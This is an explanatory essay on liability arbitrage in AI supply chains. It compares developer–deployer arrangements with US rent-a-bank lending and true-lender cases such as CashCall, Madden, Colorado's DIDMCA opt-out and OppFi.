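# Liability arbitrage in the AI supply chain: lessons from true-lender litigation and partnership banking

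## What is liability arbitrage, and who is in the AI supply chain?

Liability arbitrage means dividing a business among several companies so that legal responsibility falls on one that is exempt, out of reach or unable to pay, while others keep control and profit. The idea draws on older legal scholarship about regulatory arbitrage, the restructuring of deals to escape rules, mostly in finance and tax. It also draws on work about companies that make themselves judgment-proof by holding too little money or insurance to pay the damages a court would award.

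AI products raise the issue because few companies build one alone. Typically one company trains a general-purpose model, others adapt and distribute it, and another offers the finished product to the public. Someone injured by the product may have dealt only with the last company. American lending law has long dealt with a similar arrangement, in which nonbank lenders route loans through banks, which are exempt from many state limits on interest.

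### One product, followed along the chain

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes an app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation trains a large language model, a program that learns from a very large body of writing to produce text. The app's maker then trains that model further on data from two unrelated hospitals, which brings the number of organisations to four. If the app's maker instead bought the medical version from a specialist and used it through a cloud company, the chain would include every role that matters for liability.

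The developer is the company that trains the general-purpose model (the foundation model). The fine-tuner is the specialist that trains it further for medical notes. The cloud company hosts the medical version and resells access to it. The deployer is the company that puts the app on the market under its own name, and the doctor is the user. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, would call the patient the recipient, meaning someone who experiences what the system does without having had any part in producing it. Each party's usual position is as follows, though contracts and technical set-ups vary.

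| Party | Supplies | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The foundation model | Its own training data and tests; traffic on its own servers | The model; the rules of use; who keeps access |
| Fine-tuner | Medical training data and the adapted model | Its own data; the adapted model's test results | How the model handles medical tasks |
| Cloud reseller | Computing power, hosting, billing | Customer accounts and volume of use | Prices, availability, who may hold an account |
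| Deployer | The app, its instructions to the model, its marketing | Its own instructions, customers and complaints | Instructions, warnings, human checks, whether to sell at all |
| User (the doctor) | The recording of the visit | The finished summary | The summary, before it enters the patient's file |

Suppose the app leaves a drug allergy out of a summary. The developer may know that its model tends to drop details from long recordings, but not that a clinic relies on it for allergies. The clinic knows how it uses the summaries but doesn't know about this weakness. Reed and colleagues add that deployers are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, even though they adapt the model for the settings where harm occurs.

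One company can also fill several roles. OpenAI trains models, sells access to them and runs its own chatbot, so it is the developer when another company deploys its models, and both developer and deployer of its chatbot.

### How a model reaches a deployer

Deployers most commonly access a model over the internet through a paid application programming interface (API). The deployer's software sends text to the developer's servers and receives the model's reply, and the deployer pays according to use. The model never leaves the developer's machines. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* that the developer therefore keeps control of the running system while its customers deploy it in many different settings, usually with few checks on who those customers are.

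In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, an AI teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, had explained how to find and light matches and had talked in depth about sex. OpenAI responded by suspending FoloToy for breaking its usage policies, according to NPR's *Consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys* (2025). FoloToy could rewrite the bear's instructions, but only OpenAI could alter the underlying model or cut off FoloToy's access to it.

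A developer may also let customers fine-tune its model on its own servers. The customer uploads examples, and the developer's software adjusts a copy of the model to fit them. The customer never holds the model's weights, the numerical values that encode what it has learned. The developer can still withdraw the copy, but the copy's behaviour depends partly on data the developer did not choose.

When a developer releases downloadable weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, retrain it or strip out its safeguards. The developer sees no traffic and has no account to close, so after release its only control is whatever the licence terms can achieve in practice.

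Finally, a deployer can sell a model under its own brand. Cobbe and colleagues cite exam-monitoring software that repackaged Amazon's facial recognition service for universities, and copywriting tools that repackaged OpenAI's GPT-3. A student wrongly flagged by the exam software would see the exam company's name and might never learn that Amazon was involved. The branding is little guide to who controls the model, however, since the model may run through an API or on the deployer's own machines.

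### From regulatory arbitrage to liability arbitrage

The standard definition of regulatory arbitrage comes from Victor Fleischer's article *Regulatory Arbitrage*, whose abstract TaxProf Blog (2010) published. Fleischer describes parties who exploit a gap between the economics of a deal and the way the rules treat it, restructuring the deal to lower its regulatory cost while keeping the economics much the same. Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, defines the term more loosely as structuring activity to take advantage of gaps or differences in the law, and gives Uber's classification of its drivers as non-employees as an example. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, complains that the term has since spread so widely that some writers use it for any legal avoidance.

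Liability arbitrage is a narrower practice that shifts the cost of compensating people whom a business harms by making one company responsible while another is in control. The most similar concept in the literature is judgment-proofing. The law professor Lynn LoPucki found that virtually all judgment-proofing uses one structure, in which an operating company runs the business and carries the risk of lawsuits, a separate company owns the assets, and contracts bind the two together. Victims can sue the operating company but can collect little from it. In *The Death of Liability*, LoPucki compared the liability system to a poker game in which players can win the pot without putting their chips in it.

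Companies usually divide up work for reasons unrelated to lawsuits, though. Training a leading model takes money and expertise that few companies have. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues treat the spread of AI supply chains as a sign of a maturing industry, since it cuts costs and allows specialisation. A working test for telling ordinary division of work from liability arbitrage is whether the arrangement would still make sense if every party had the same legal duties and could pay damages.

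In a hypothetical example, a chatbot causes $4 million of harm a year for which courts would award damages. Its developer could offer it directly, but instead has a small separate company offer it, which adds $1 million a year in fees and duplicated staff. The small company has $500,000 and no insurance. If victims can reach only that company, they collect at most $500,000 and bear the other $3.5 million themselves. The split therefore saves the two companies $3.5 million in damages and costs them $1 million. If both companies owed victims the same duties and could pay, the harm would cost them $4 million with or without the split, so there would be no reason to spend the extra $1 million on using the small company.

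The medical app, by contrast, is not liability arbitrage. Its maker might save tens of millions of dollars by renting a model rather than training one, and it would save that money however the law divided liability.

Because real arrangements mix motives, the criterion works better on single features than on whole supply chains. For example, renting the model may make sense apart from its effect on liability, while selling the app through a shell company does not. Applying the criterion also requires facts about costs and payments that companies seldom publish. And a gap in responsibility can open without anyone planning it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, 2025) describes AI supply chains as having developed with little shared planning, which has encouraged assumptions of minimal responsibility that benefit the more powerful companies. An unplanned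 gap can still leave a patient unable to collect, so ruling out arbitrage does not settle who ought to pay.

### The legal ideas involved

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes foreseeable harm to someone owed that care. The victim normally has to show what the defendant did wrong, which is hard when nobody specifically programmed the error. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes that courts handling negligence claims borrow a malfunction rule from product liability cases, where a court can sometimes infer a defect from the failure itself.

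Strict product liability makes even a careful manufacturer or commercial seller liable for harm caused by a defective product. The case then depends on whether the thing was a product, whether it was defective and who made it. American law has a separate strict liability rule for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite, and Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing the most advanced AI to such activities.

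A person or company is also generally responsible for wrongs its agent commits in doing the job. In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on another's behalf and under its control. The software industry also uses "agent" for a program that acts with little or no human oversight, and *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) is about these programs. The legal meaning matters more for a chain of companies, where the question is whether the developer controlled the deployer so closely that the deployer was acting for it.

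When a court finds several parties responsible, it has to divide the loss. Suppose a patient loses $1 million, and a court assigns 20% of the responsibility to the developer, 30% to the fine-tuner and 50% to the deployer, which has only $100,000. If each owes only its own share, the patient collects $200,000, $300,000 and $100,000, and loses the remaining $400,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole $1 million from the developer. The developer then has recourse, a right to recover the others' shares from them, but it will get back only $400,000, so it bears $600,000 of the loss. The rule therefore determines whether the victim or a solvent company bears the $400,000 that the deployer can't pay. American states differ on when joint and several liability applies.

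An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's legal losses. If the deployer had indemnified the developer, the developer could in principle pass its own $200,000 share down as well, but the promise is worth nothing in this example because the deployer's money is already gone. An indemnity between companies does not reduce what the patient can claim.

### The accountability horizon

All these rules work better when the parties know who did what. Cobbe and colleagues coined the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows its direct contract partners, and perhaps their partners, but may know nothing about companies further along the chain. Even when it knows who the other companies are, it has incomplete information about what they do. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often no one in the chain knows enough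 about both how a system was made and how it is used to assess its risks reliably.

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues tested one consequence by modelling a company that has to explain the predictions of an AI hiring tool assembled from other companies' models. The company cannot probe those models directly, so it must build its explanation from those its suppliers provide. The final explanation became less faithful as the chain grew longer and wider. Limited visibility also affects ordinary operation. *Position is Power* (2025) deals with system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model before any user types. Each company in the chain can add its own system prompt but see only that one, although together the prompts shape every reply.

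Another toy illustrates how a model developer may not know who is using its model. In December 2025 Futurism, a technology news site, reported PIRG's finding that the Alilo Smart AI bunny, an $84.99 toy for children three and up, would discuss sexual topics. Alilo claimed the toy ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. According to the news report *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, OpenAI replied that it had no direct relationship with Alilo, had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain, and was investigating. Alilo's claim may have been false, but if the company was buying access through an intermediary, OpenAI's records would probably show only the intermediary's account.

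Developers' limited knowledge of how their models are used is partly a choice. PIRG later tried signing up as a customer of several developers, and Futurism reported in 2026 that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms in under 15 minutes each. Cobbe and colleagues suggest borrowing "know your customer" checks from finance, though these let a company see only a step or two further along the supply chain.

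They also doubt that a provider with limited visibility has limited control, since service terms commonly let it change or withdraw a model at will while disclaiming responsibility for its use. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) concludes that recording a downstream company as the system's owner does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control.

### What the November 2026 mapping measured

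Until recently, nobody had much data on who supplies whom. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) began with 36 organisations that make large models and ran web searches on each for every month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract every relationship between two parties from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and similar documents. The resulting dataset covers about 9,700 organisations, but most of the analysis uses a stricter set of 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties.

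The most connected tenth of companies account for about 80% of the ties. For ties involving AI models, the figure is 85%, and those ties are as concentrated among 1,204 companies as if about 28 held equal shares and the rest had none. Concentration has tended to rise even as more companies have joined. The data also include resellers like the one in the medical example. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reached OpenAI's models through a Microsoft Azure licence, and Microsoft appears as an investor in OpenAI in all 48 months. A reseller can therefore have a stake in the developer's profits, which matters when tracing where the money in a chain ends up.

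The extraction seems fairly reliable. Of 50 relationships the team reviewed by hand, 45 were right on every point, one had the wrong status and four could no longer be checked. Coverage is the larger weakness. Public documents omit private deals, the search favours large model makers, and about 80% of the relationships rest on a single document. The measure also counts relationships and does not measure revenue. It can show that one company supplies another, but its categories do not include who indemnifies whom, who holds insurance or how two companies split revenue.

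### Why compare it with lending

In American lending, critics use the term "rent-a-bank" for partnerships in which a bank makes the loan on paper, while a non-bank company typically finds the borrower and soon takes over most of the loan's risk and profit. Courts have spent decades deciding whether the lender named in the contract was the real one, by asking who put up the money, who stood to lose it and who designed the programme. An AI supply chain can have more links, and the company facing the public may be foreign or have almost no money, whereas the bank's advantage was a legal exemption. But a patient suing over the medical app would want answers to much the same questions.

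## How does a rent-a-bank loan work, and when have courts looked past it?

In a rent-a-bank partnership, the bank supplies an exemption from interest limits in the borrower's state that its partner cannot get alone. The exemption comes from a dispute over credit cards. In the 1970s, a national bank in Omaha offered cards to Minnesotans at rates that Nebraska allowed, up to 18% a year on balances under $1,000. Minnesota's limit was 12%. A customer who owed a steady $500 would pay $90 a year in interest instead of $60. Marquette National Bank of Minneapolis, which was competing for the same customers, sued.

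In *Marquette v. First of Omaha* (1978), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the National Bank Act lets a national bank charge the interest rate allowed by the state where it is located, even when its borrowers live elsewhere. The Omaha bank could therefore charge Nebraska's rate to borrowers in Minnesota. Justice William Brennan acknowledged in the opinion that this could weaken state usury laws, which cap interest rates, and wrote that any correction was up to Congress.

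Lawyers call this power rate exportation, because the bank applies its home state's interest rate rule to borrowers in other states. States soon began competing to host banks. South Dakota dropped its cap in 1980 and Citibank moved its card business there. Delaware loosened its limits the following year.

Also in 1980, Congress gave state-chartered banks the same power so that they could compete with national banks. The provision is section 521 of the Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act (DIDMCA), also known as section 27 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. It lets a state bank charge either the rate its home state allows or one percentage point above a Federal Reserve discount rate, whichever is higher, according to the Congressional Research Service's *En Banc Tenth Circuit to Consider Scope of DIDMCA Opt-Out Provision* (2026).

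A non-bank lender, by contrast, must obey the interest-rate cap, and usually the licensing rules, of every state where its borrowers live. It cannot lawfully lend at 160% a year in a state with a 36% cap, while a bank from a state without a cap can lawfully make the same loan to the same person.

### One loan, step by step

Suppose someone in a state with a 36% cap on interest rates looks online for a $3,000 loan. She clicks an advertisement the non-bank paid for and lands on its website, which carries the non-bank's brand and mentions the bank in small print.

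The next step is underwriting, the decision whether to lend to her and on what terms. The non-bank's software checks her income and credit record and approves her within minutes. The bank has signed off on the criteria, though the non-bank typically proposed them.

The bank then sends her the $3,000. Her contract names the bank as lender, sets the rate at 160%, and applies the law of the bank's home state, which has no cap on interest rates.

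A few days later the non-bank buys 95% of the receivables, meaning the right to collect what she owes. The bank still owns the account and keeps the other 5% of the receivables, so it gets 5% of whatever she pays. The non-bank now services the account, which means it sends the statements, takes the payments and chases her if she falls behind.

For simplicity, we assume that she owes the full $3,000 all year and repays it at the end. Most real loans of this kind have instalments, which shrink the balance and the interest. She pays $400 a month in interest, or $4,800 over the year. At 36% she would pay $90 a month, or $1,080. If the non-bank buys its share at face value and no other fees change hands, the two companies divide the loan like this.

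| | Bank (5%) | Non-bank (95%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at stake after the sale | $150 | $2,850 | $3,000 |
| Received if she repays in full | $390 | $7,410 | $7,800 |
| Interest earned | $240 | $4,560 | $4,800 |
| Lost if she never pays anything | $150 | $2,850 | $3,000 |

The non-bank needs the bank's cash for only a few days. If the same interest-rate cap applied to both companies, the non-bank would have little reason to give up $240 of interest and take on the trouble of a partnership, so this looks like liability arbitrage under the working test. A partnership loan at 20% is harder to classify, since it would be legal in most states without the bank, and the non-bank may want one set of terms nationwide.

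The high rate also lets the programme lend to riskier borrowers. Take 100 such loans, $300,000 in all, and suppose that borrowers either repay in full or pay nothing. At 160%, 39 full repayments recover the principal, so 61 borrowers could default before the programme lost any of it. At 36%, it would need 74 repayments, so only 26 could default. Advertising, staff and the cost of money would lower the number of defaults possible without a loss at either rate. Lenders conclude that caps shut out riskier borrowers. *Federal Judge to Weigh Whether Oregon Can Stop Out-of-State Lenders* (Megaw, 2026) reports this warning from a lawsuit over Oregon's cap. But by the same arithmetic, a lender can profit from a programme in which most customers fail to repay, which is one reason states have caps.

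### Does the exemption survive the sale?

The bank's right to charge 160% is clear enough while it holds the loan, but whether the non-bank can keep charging that rate after buying the loan is a separate question. The industry relies on the "valid when made" rule, under which a loan that was lawful at the start stays lawful when the lender sells it. Supporters trace the rule to nineteenth-century cases such as *Nichols v. Fearson* (1833), in which the Supreme Court held that a later usurious deal could not invalidate a contract that was free of usury at the outset. There is also a commercial argument for the rule. If the buyer of the $3,000 loan could collect only $1,080 in interest, it would pay the bank far less, and a bank that can't sell its loans at a good price can't make as many.

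The federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont reached a different result in *Madden v. Midland Funding* (2015). Saliha Madden, a New Yorker, owed about $5,000 on a credit card from a national bank in Delaware. The bank wrote off the debt and sold it to Midland, a debt buyer, whose affiliate demanded 27% interest. In New York, charging more than 25% is a crime. The court held that Midland could not rely on the bank's exemption because Midland was not a national bank or acting for one, and the bank had kept no stake in the account. The court reasoned that applying New York's cap to Midland might lower the price banks get for bad debts but would not significantly interfere with the bank's own powers. The judges did not discuss the valid-when-made doctrine, which became one of the main complaints about the decision.

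The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2016, even though the federal government's lawyers had told it the ruling was wrong. In *How Does Legal Enforceability Affect Consumer Lending?* (2017), Colleen Honigsberg, Robert Jackson and Richard Squire found that online lenders lent less to people with low credit scores in New York and Connecticut after the ruling.

In 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many state banks, adopted rules under which interest that is lawful before a loan is sold remains lawful afterwards. A federal judge in California upheld both rules in 2022. That settles the point for most practical purposes, but another court could disagree, because in 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings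 of unclear statutes.

The *Madden* decision also helps explain the design of the loan above. The court had stressed that the Delaware bank kept nothing, so a partnership is safer if the bank still owns the account and keeps a share of the receivables, which is 5% in this example.

### Which company made the loan?

The valid-when-made doctrine protects a loan's buyer only if the bank really made the loan. Under the true-lender doctrine, a court may decide that the non-bank was the lender from the beginning, in which case there was never an exempt loan to sell. Both doctrines can therefore be good law at once, and the 2020 rules did not settle who the lender is. Later that year, the OCC tried to close that gap with a rule that treated a national bank as the lender whenever the contract named it as the lender or it funded the loan, but Congress repealed the rule in 2021.

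Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, argues in *Rent-a-Bank* (2021) that the true-lender doctrine is a modern use of a very old principle. Lenders have always disguised loans to evade usury laws. A lender might "buy" a borrower's property and agree to sell it back at a higher price, or lend at the legal rate on condition that the borrower also buy overpriced goods. Courts responded by looking at the substance of the deal. In *Scott v. Lloyd* (1835), which concerned the supposed purchase of an annuity secured on houses in Alexandria, the Supreme Court observed that the usury statute would have no force if lenders could escape it by changing a contract's form. Levitin sees the bank's name on the paperwork as another such disguise, so he thinks a judge who looks behind it is not inventing a new limit on banks.

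Levitin also doubts the historical basis of the "valid when made" rule. The old cases, as he reads them, were about whether selling a note at a discount could make a lawful loan usurious. Nobody in them claimed to acquire a privilege that the law gave only to the seller. This is a good historical objection, but the commercial argument for the rule would hold even if the rule were new.

Courts use different tests to identify the true lender. Under the predominant economic interest test, the true lender is the company that bears most of the loan's risk and takes most of its profit. Other courts weigh all the circumstances, including who designed and ran the programme, and some consider only whether the named lender was a sham at the start. Several states have written a version of the economic interest test into anti-evasion statutes.

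Within days of the $3,000 loan being funded, the non-bank stands to lose $2,850 or earn $4,560, while the bank stands to lose $150 or earn $240. Under the economic test, a court would treat the non-bank as the lender and apply the 36% cap. Some states would then cancel the $3,720 of excess interest, and others would void the loan, so the lender could collect nothing.

If a court looked only at who ended up with the risk and profit, the test would also catch ordinary loan sales. A bank that sells a mortgage to an investor a month after closing has passed on nearly all of both, but few people would say that the investor made the mortgage. The court therefore has to look at how the parties reached that split. In a rent-a-bank programme, the buyer finds the borrower, promises in advance to take the loan and often protects the bank against legal trouble, and the bank takes little risk on whether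 the borrower will repay.

There is also no agreed threshold. If the bank kept 51% of the receivables, it would hold the predominant interest, and the borrower would still pay 160%. The non-bank would give up $2,448 of interest for the bank's exemption instead of $240, although it would also have less of its own money at stake. The test makes the arrangement more expensive for the non-bank but doesn't limit the price of the loan. One could see that as a defect, or as the purpose of an anti-evasion rule, because a bank that bears half the loss has a reason to care whether the borrower can pay.

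Lenders also argue that section 27 gives federal protection to loans made by banks, and that a state can't withdraw it by relabelling the lender. States reply that section 27 governs what a bank may charge, so a court must first establish whether a bank made the loan.

### CashCall and Western Sky

CashCall, a California consumer lender, has had lending arrangements with both banks and a company on tribal land. Judge Eric Miller recounts the history in *Consumer Fin. Prot. Bureau v. Cashcall, Inc* (2022), a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Until 2006 CashCall lent mainly in California. It wanted to expand but feared that other states' usury laws would make this unprofitable, so it paid two state-chartered banks to make loans, which it then bought and serviced.

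The FDIC pressed the banks to end their partnerships, and CashCall bought its last loan from a bank in November 2008. In 2009 Maryland ordered CashCall to pay a $5.6 million penalty for what it called a "rent-a-bank" scheme. A West Virginia trial court applied the predominant economic interest test and found that CashCall was the real lender, and the state's highest court upheld the outcome in 2014.

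CashCall then looked for a partner beyond the reach of state law. In 2009 a member of the Cheyenne River Sioux Tribe formed Western Sky Financial, a South Dakota company with offices on the tribe's reservation. A CashCall subsidiary funded the account from which Western Sky made loans. CashCall promised to buy every loan and did so within days, before the borrowers had made any payments, after which it had all the gains and risk. It also serviced the loans, created another company to collect from people who defaulted, and promised to indemnify Western Sky for the cost of any legal or regulatory action, which left Western Sky with practically nothing at stake.

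The loans were for up to $10,000, at rates from 89% to 169%. None of the borrowers lived on the reservation. They applied online or by telephone, at first to CashCall's agents in California, and signed on a Western Sky website that ran on CashCall's servers. The contract named Western Sky as the lender and provided that tribal law, and no state's law, governed the loan. CashCall had consulted a scholar of federal Indian law, who advised that the plan "should work but likely won't".

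By early 2011 several states had begun enforcement actions. CashCall stopped buying the loans in September 2013, and Western Sky closed because it could not carry on without CashCall. That December the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that polices consumer lending, sued CashCall and its founder and sole owner, J. Paul Reddam.

Congress has barred the CFPB from setting an interest cap, so the agency framed the case as one of deception. It argued that CashCall had misled borrowers by demanding payment on loans that were wholly or partly void under the laws of 16 states (later narrowed to 13). This theory worked only if state law governed the loans, and in 2016 a federal district court in Los Angeles held that it did. The court found that CashCall was the true lender because it had supplied the money and borne the risk. The tribe therefore had no substantial relationship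 to the loans, so the choice of tribal law failed and the loans were void or uncollectible under state law. The court also held Reddam personally liable.

CashCall argued that the CFPB was turning violations of state law into federal ones. The court said that Congress had not meant every state violation to count as a federal one, but that some could. It imposed a $10.3 million penalty and refused to order restitution, and both sides appealed.

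In 2022 the Ninth Circuit upheld the finding of liability. It too refused to apply tribal law, but it relied on ordinary principles for deciding which law governs a contract. Western Sky's involvement served only to help CashCall escape state law, so there was no reasonable basis for choosing the tribe's. The court did not set a true-lender test for other cases, and it did not need to consider a bank's exemption because no bank took part in these loans. That limits the decision as a precedent. A court hearing a bank partnership case can follow the Ninth Circuit in looking at economic substance, but it must also deal with section 27, a federal statute, and not just a clause the parties wrote.

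The Ninth Circuit sent the penalty and restitution back to the district court, which ordered CashCall to repay $134 million. CashCall asked the court to deduct the $93 million it had lent to consumers and never got back, which would have left $41 million. The court refused, reasoning that CashCall's losses gave it no right to keep illegal interest and fees. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the award in January 2025 and held that CashCall had waived its right to a jury.

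The award stands because the Supreme Court has since declined to hear the case, as American Banker's *CFPB to get $134M from CashCall as 12-year legal saga ends* reported. It is less certain that borrowers will receive the money. The CFPB's leadership under the Trump administration has dropped more than half of the agency's lawsuits and abandoned several settlements it had already won, and American Banker could not establish whether the agency would try to collect.

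### Taking the exemption away

A true-lender suit disputes who may use the bank's exemption, whereas Colorado has tried to remove the exemption itself. Section 525 of DIDMCA lets a state opt out of section 521 for loans "made in such State", and in 2023 Colorado did so for consumer credit. It announced that it would enforce its caps on loans that state-chartered banks in other states make to Coloradans. If it can, it won't matter for those loans whether the bank or its partner is the true lender, because the caps will apply to both.

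Several banking trade associations sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, and the case, *National Association of Industrial Bankers v. Weiser*, depends on where a bank loan is "made". The associations argue that a loan is made where the bank is, so a Utah bank's loan to someone in Denver is made in Utah and Colorado's opt-out does not apply to it. Colorado argues that a loan is made in the state if either the bank or the borrower is there.

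A federal district court sided with the banks in 2024 and barred Colorado from enforcing its caps against the associations' members. It reasoned that in everyday speech only lenders make loans. On 10 November 2025 a panel of the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Colorado, reversed that ruling by two votes to one. Consumer Finance Monitor's *National Association of Industrial Bankers v. Weiser* (2025) quotes the panel's description of the question as "an issue of first impression", meaning that no earlier court had settled it. The majority read "made" as "executed". Since an executed loan needs both a lender and a borrower, a loan was made in Colorado if either was located there.

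Judge Veronica Rossman dissented. She wrote that banking statutes use both "make" and "made" to describe what a bank does. She also gave weight to the 1980 Act's purpose of putting state banks on an equal footing with national banks. No state can opt out of the National Bank Act, so Colorado's reading would subject state banks based elsewhere to a cap that doesn't apply to national banks.

The panel's ruling lasted less than five months. On 2 April 2026, in *National Association of Industrial Bankers v. Weiser*, the Tenth Circuit vacated the judgment and agreed to rehear the case before its full bench, eleven judges after one stood aside. The district court's injunction therefore remains in force. The FDIC, the OCC, 20 state attorneys general and 50 state bankers' associations had filed briefs supporting the banks, according to American Banker's *Appeals court vacates Colorado 'rent-a-bank'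 ban on rates*.

In its order, the court asked the parties six questions, most of them about the words "loans made in such State", and Orrick's *Supplemental briefing concludes in Tenth Circuit's Colorado DIDMCA opt-out case* (2026) summarises the answers. The associations argue that sections 521 and 525 should be read together, so that both the permitted rate and the opt-out depend on where the bank does its lending work. Colorado disagrees, noting that section 521 refers to the state "where the bank is located" and that Congress could have repeated that phrase in section 525 if it had meant the same thing. It adds that under the banks' reading the opt-out would be largely illusory, since it would restrict only Colorado's own banks.

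Section 521 lets a state bank charge its home state's rate or an alternative ceiling of one point above the discount rate, whichever is higher. If Colorado's opt-out covers only banks in Colorado, they lose only the alternative ceiling, because Colorado's rate is already their home rate. That ceiling is worth almost nothing today. Even at the discount rate's 2023 peak of 5.5%, it came to 6.5%, far below the usual caps on consumer loans. But when Congress passed the Act in March 1980, the discount rate was 13% and the ceiling 14%, above the usury limits of many states, so an opt-out confined to local banks would have mattered. This history supports the banks' reading and fits Rossman's point that the 1970s statutes behind section 525 were concerned with lending inside a state. But on that reading, section 525 is now close to useless to a state that wants to stop imported rates.

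The full court heard argument on 18 August 2026. The judges sounded sceptical of Colorado's position, according to Berry (2026), *Judges seem poised to side with banks on state rate caps*. Law360's *10th Circ. Revisits Banks' Challenge To Colo. Opt-Out Law* reported that they pressed the lawyers on how the state's law would work in practice. Questions at argument are an imperfect guide to votes. The court appears not to have ruled by early December, and American Banker had forecast a decision in the first half of 2027.

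If Colorado wins, a non-bank lender that loses its state-chartered partner could still avoid the state's rate caps by partnering with a national bank. National banks could continue to charge Colorado borrowers the rates their home states allow, as the associations themselves point out. To apply its caps to such a partnership, Colorado would again have to argue that the non-bank is the true lender.

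Oregon has followed Colorado anyway. State regulators found more than 31,000 loans above the 36% cap since 2020, worth at least $61 million, some at annual rates over 100%. Oregon's opt-out took effect on 5 June 2026 and covers consumer finance loans of up to $50,000. Trade groups sued, and on 3 December Judge Ann Aiken left most of the law in force while the case proceeds (Megaw, 2026, *Judge Lets Oregon Keep Enforcing Its 36% Loan Interest Cap*). Aiken recognised that the banks had raised serious questions of federal law, but found that the balance of hardships and the public interest did not justify suspending the whole statute. She blocked one provision, which applied the cap to loans that Oregonians had travelled to another state to sign, as long as the payments came from an Oregon bank account. She held that Oregon was regulating business done wholly outside its borders in those cases.

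Iowa is the only other state that currently opts out, and the Congressional Research Service noted in May that Rhode Island was considering it. Congress may settle the matter before the courts do. The American Lending Fairness Act of 2026 (H.R. 7866) would repeal section 525 and let a state opt out only for banks it charters. Eighteen attorneys general, led by Oregon's Dan Rayfield, urged the House in November to reject the bill (Nguyen 2026, *AG Rayfield Leads Coalition Urging Congress to Reject Giveaway to Predatory Lenders*). Under the bill, a lender that wanted to charge an Oregonian 160% interest would need only a partner bank chartered outside Oregon.

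## Why did the same argument fail against OppFi in 2026?

The argument that beat CashCall failed against OppFi because the California court asked a narrower question. The state's regulator claimed that OppFi, a Chicago company that arranges high-interest loans online, was the true lender of loans made in a Utah bank's name. OppFi found the borrowers, bought at least 95% of what they owed within days and collected their payments. A court looking for the company with most of the money at stake would easily have chosen OppFi. The Los Angeles judge instead asked whether the bank was a sham when it made the loans, and decided without a trial that it was not.

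Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Minute Order* (2022) quotes the regulator's allegation that OppFi had held a California lending licence since 2014 and had made loans directly. From January 2020, a state law known as AB 539 capped what lenders could charge on consumer loans of $2,500 to $9,999 at 36% plus the federal funds rate. OppFi's loans in California came through FinWise Bank of Utah, a state with no cap, and OppFi-branded loans could cost up to 160% a year, according to LexBlog's *Opportunity Financial's Lawsuit Against California's Financial Services Regulator Signals Continued Fight* (2022).

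In March 2022 OppFi sued to stop the regulator, the Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI), from applying the cap to these loans. The DFPI countersued in April, seeking penalties of at least $100 million and restitution for at least 38,000 borrowers. At that stage it relied on the predominant economic interest test from the CashCall litigation. In September a judge refused to dismiss the DFPI's claim, holding that the court had to look at the substance of the loans to identify the lender (Inside Class Actions, *California Court Applies Substance Over Form, Allows True Lender Claim to Proceed*, 2022).

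In October 2023 the court denied the DFPI a preliminary injunction because the department had not shown that it was likely to prove FinWise a sham. After two more years of evidence-gathering, OppFi asked for summary judgment, which lets a judge decide a case without a trial if the evidence leaves no real dispute of fact. Judge Gary Roberts granted it on 19 May 2026 in Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Statement of Decision* (2026). After a tentative ruling in February, he had told OppFi, as the winning side, to draft the statement, and he gave the DFPI a chance to object. Some of the wording may therefore come from OppFi's lawyers, though Roberts adopted the reasoning as his own.

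### What makes a lender a dummy?

The test comes from *Janisse v. Winston Investment Co.* (1957), a California appeals court decision. As Roberts recounts it, the borrowers went through a loan broker, and Winston agreed to lend them $3,055. They signed a promissory note for $4,700 that named a Mr. Gudmundsen as the person they owed. Gudmundsen put up no money and passed the note to Winston, which had funded the loan.

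Winston wanted a middleman because usury law limits the interest on a loan but generally not the discount at which an investor buys an existing debt. If Gudmundsen had really lent $4,700 and then sold the note for $3,055, Winston's gain of $1,645 would have been a lawful discount. But the court called Gudmundsen a "dummy", so Winston had lent the $3,055 itself and the $1,645 was interest, more than half the loan.

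Under the dummy-lender test, a judge may look behind the paperwork only to find out whether the named lender was a front for someone else's usurious loan. The California Supreme Court held in 1932 that a contract must require usury "in its inception" to break the law, so later events cannot make a lawful loan usurious. In 1979 an appeal court applied this rule to a loan that a bank had sold to a buyer with no exemption of its own, reasoning that any other rule would make it uneconomic for banks to sell their loans.

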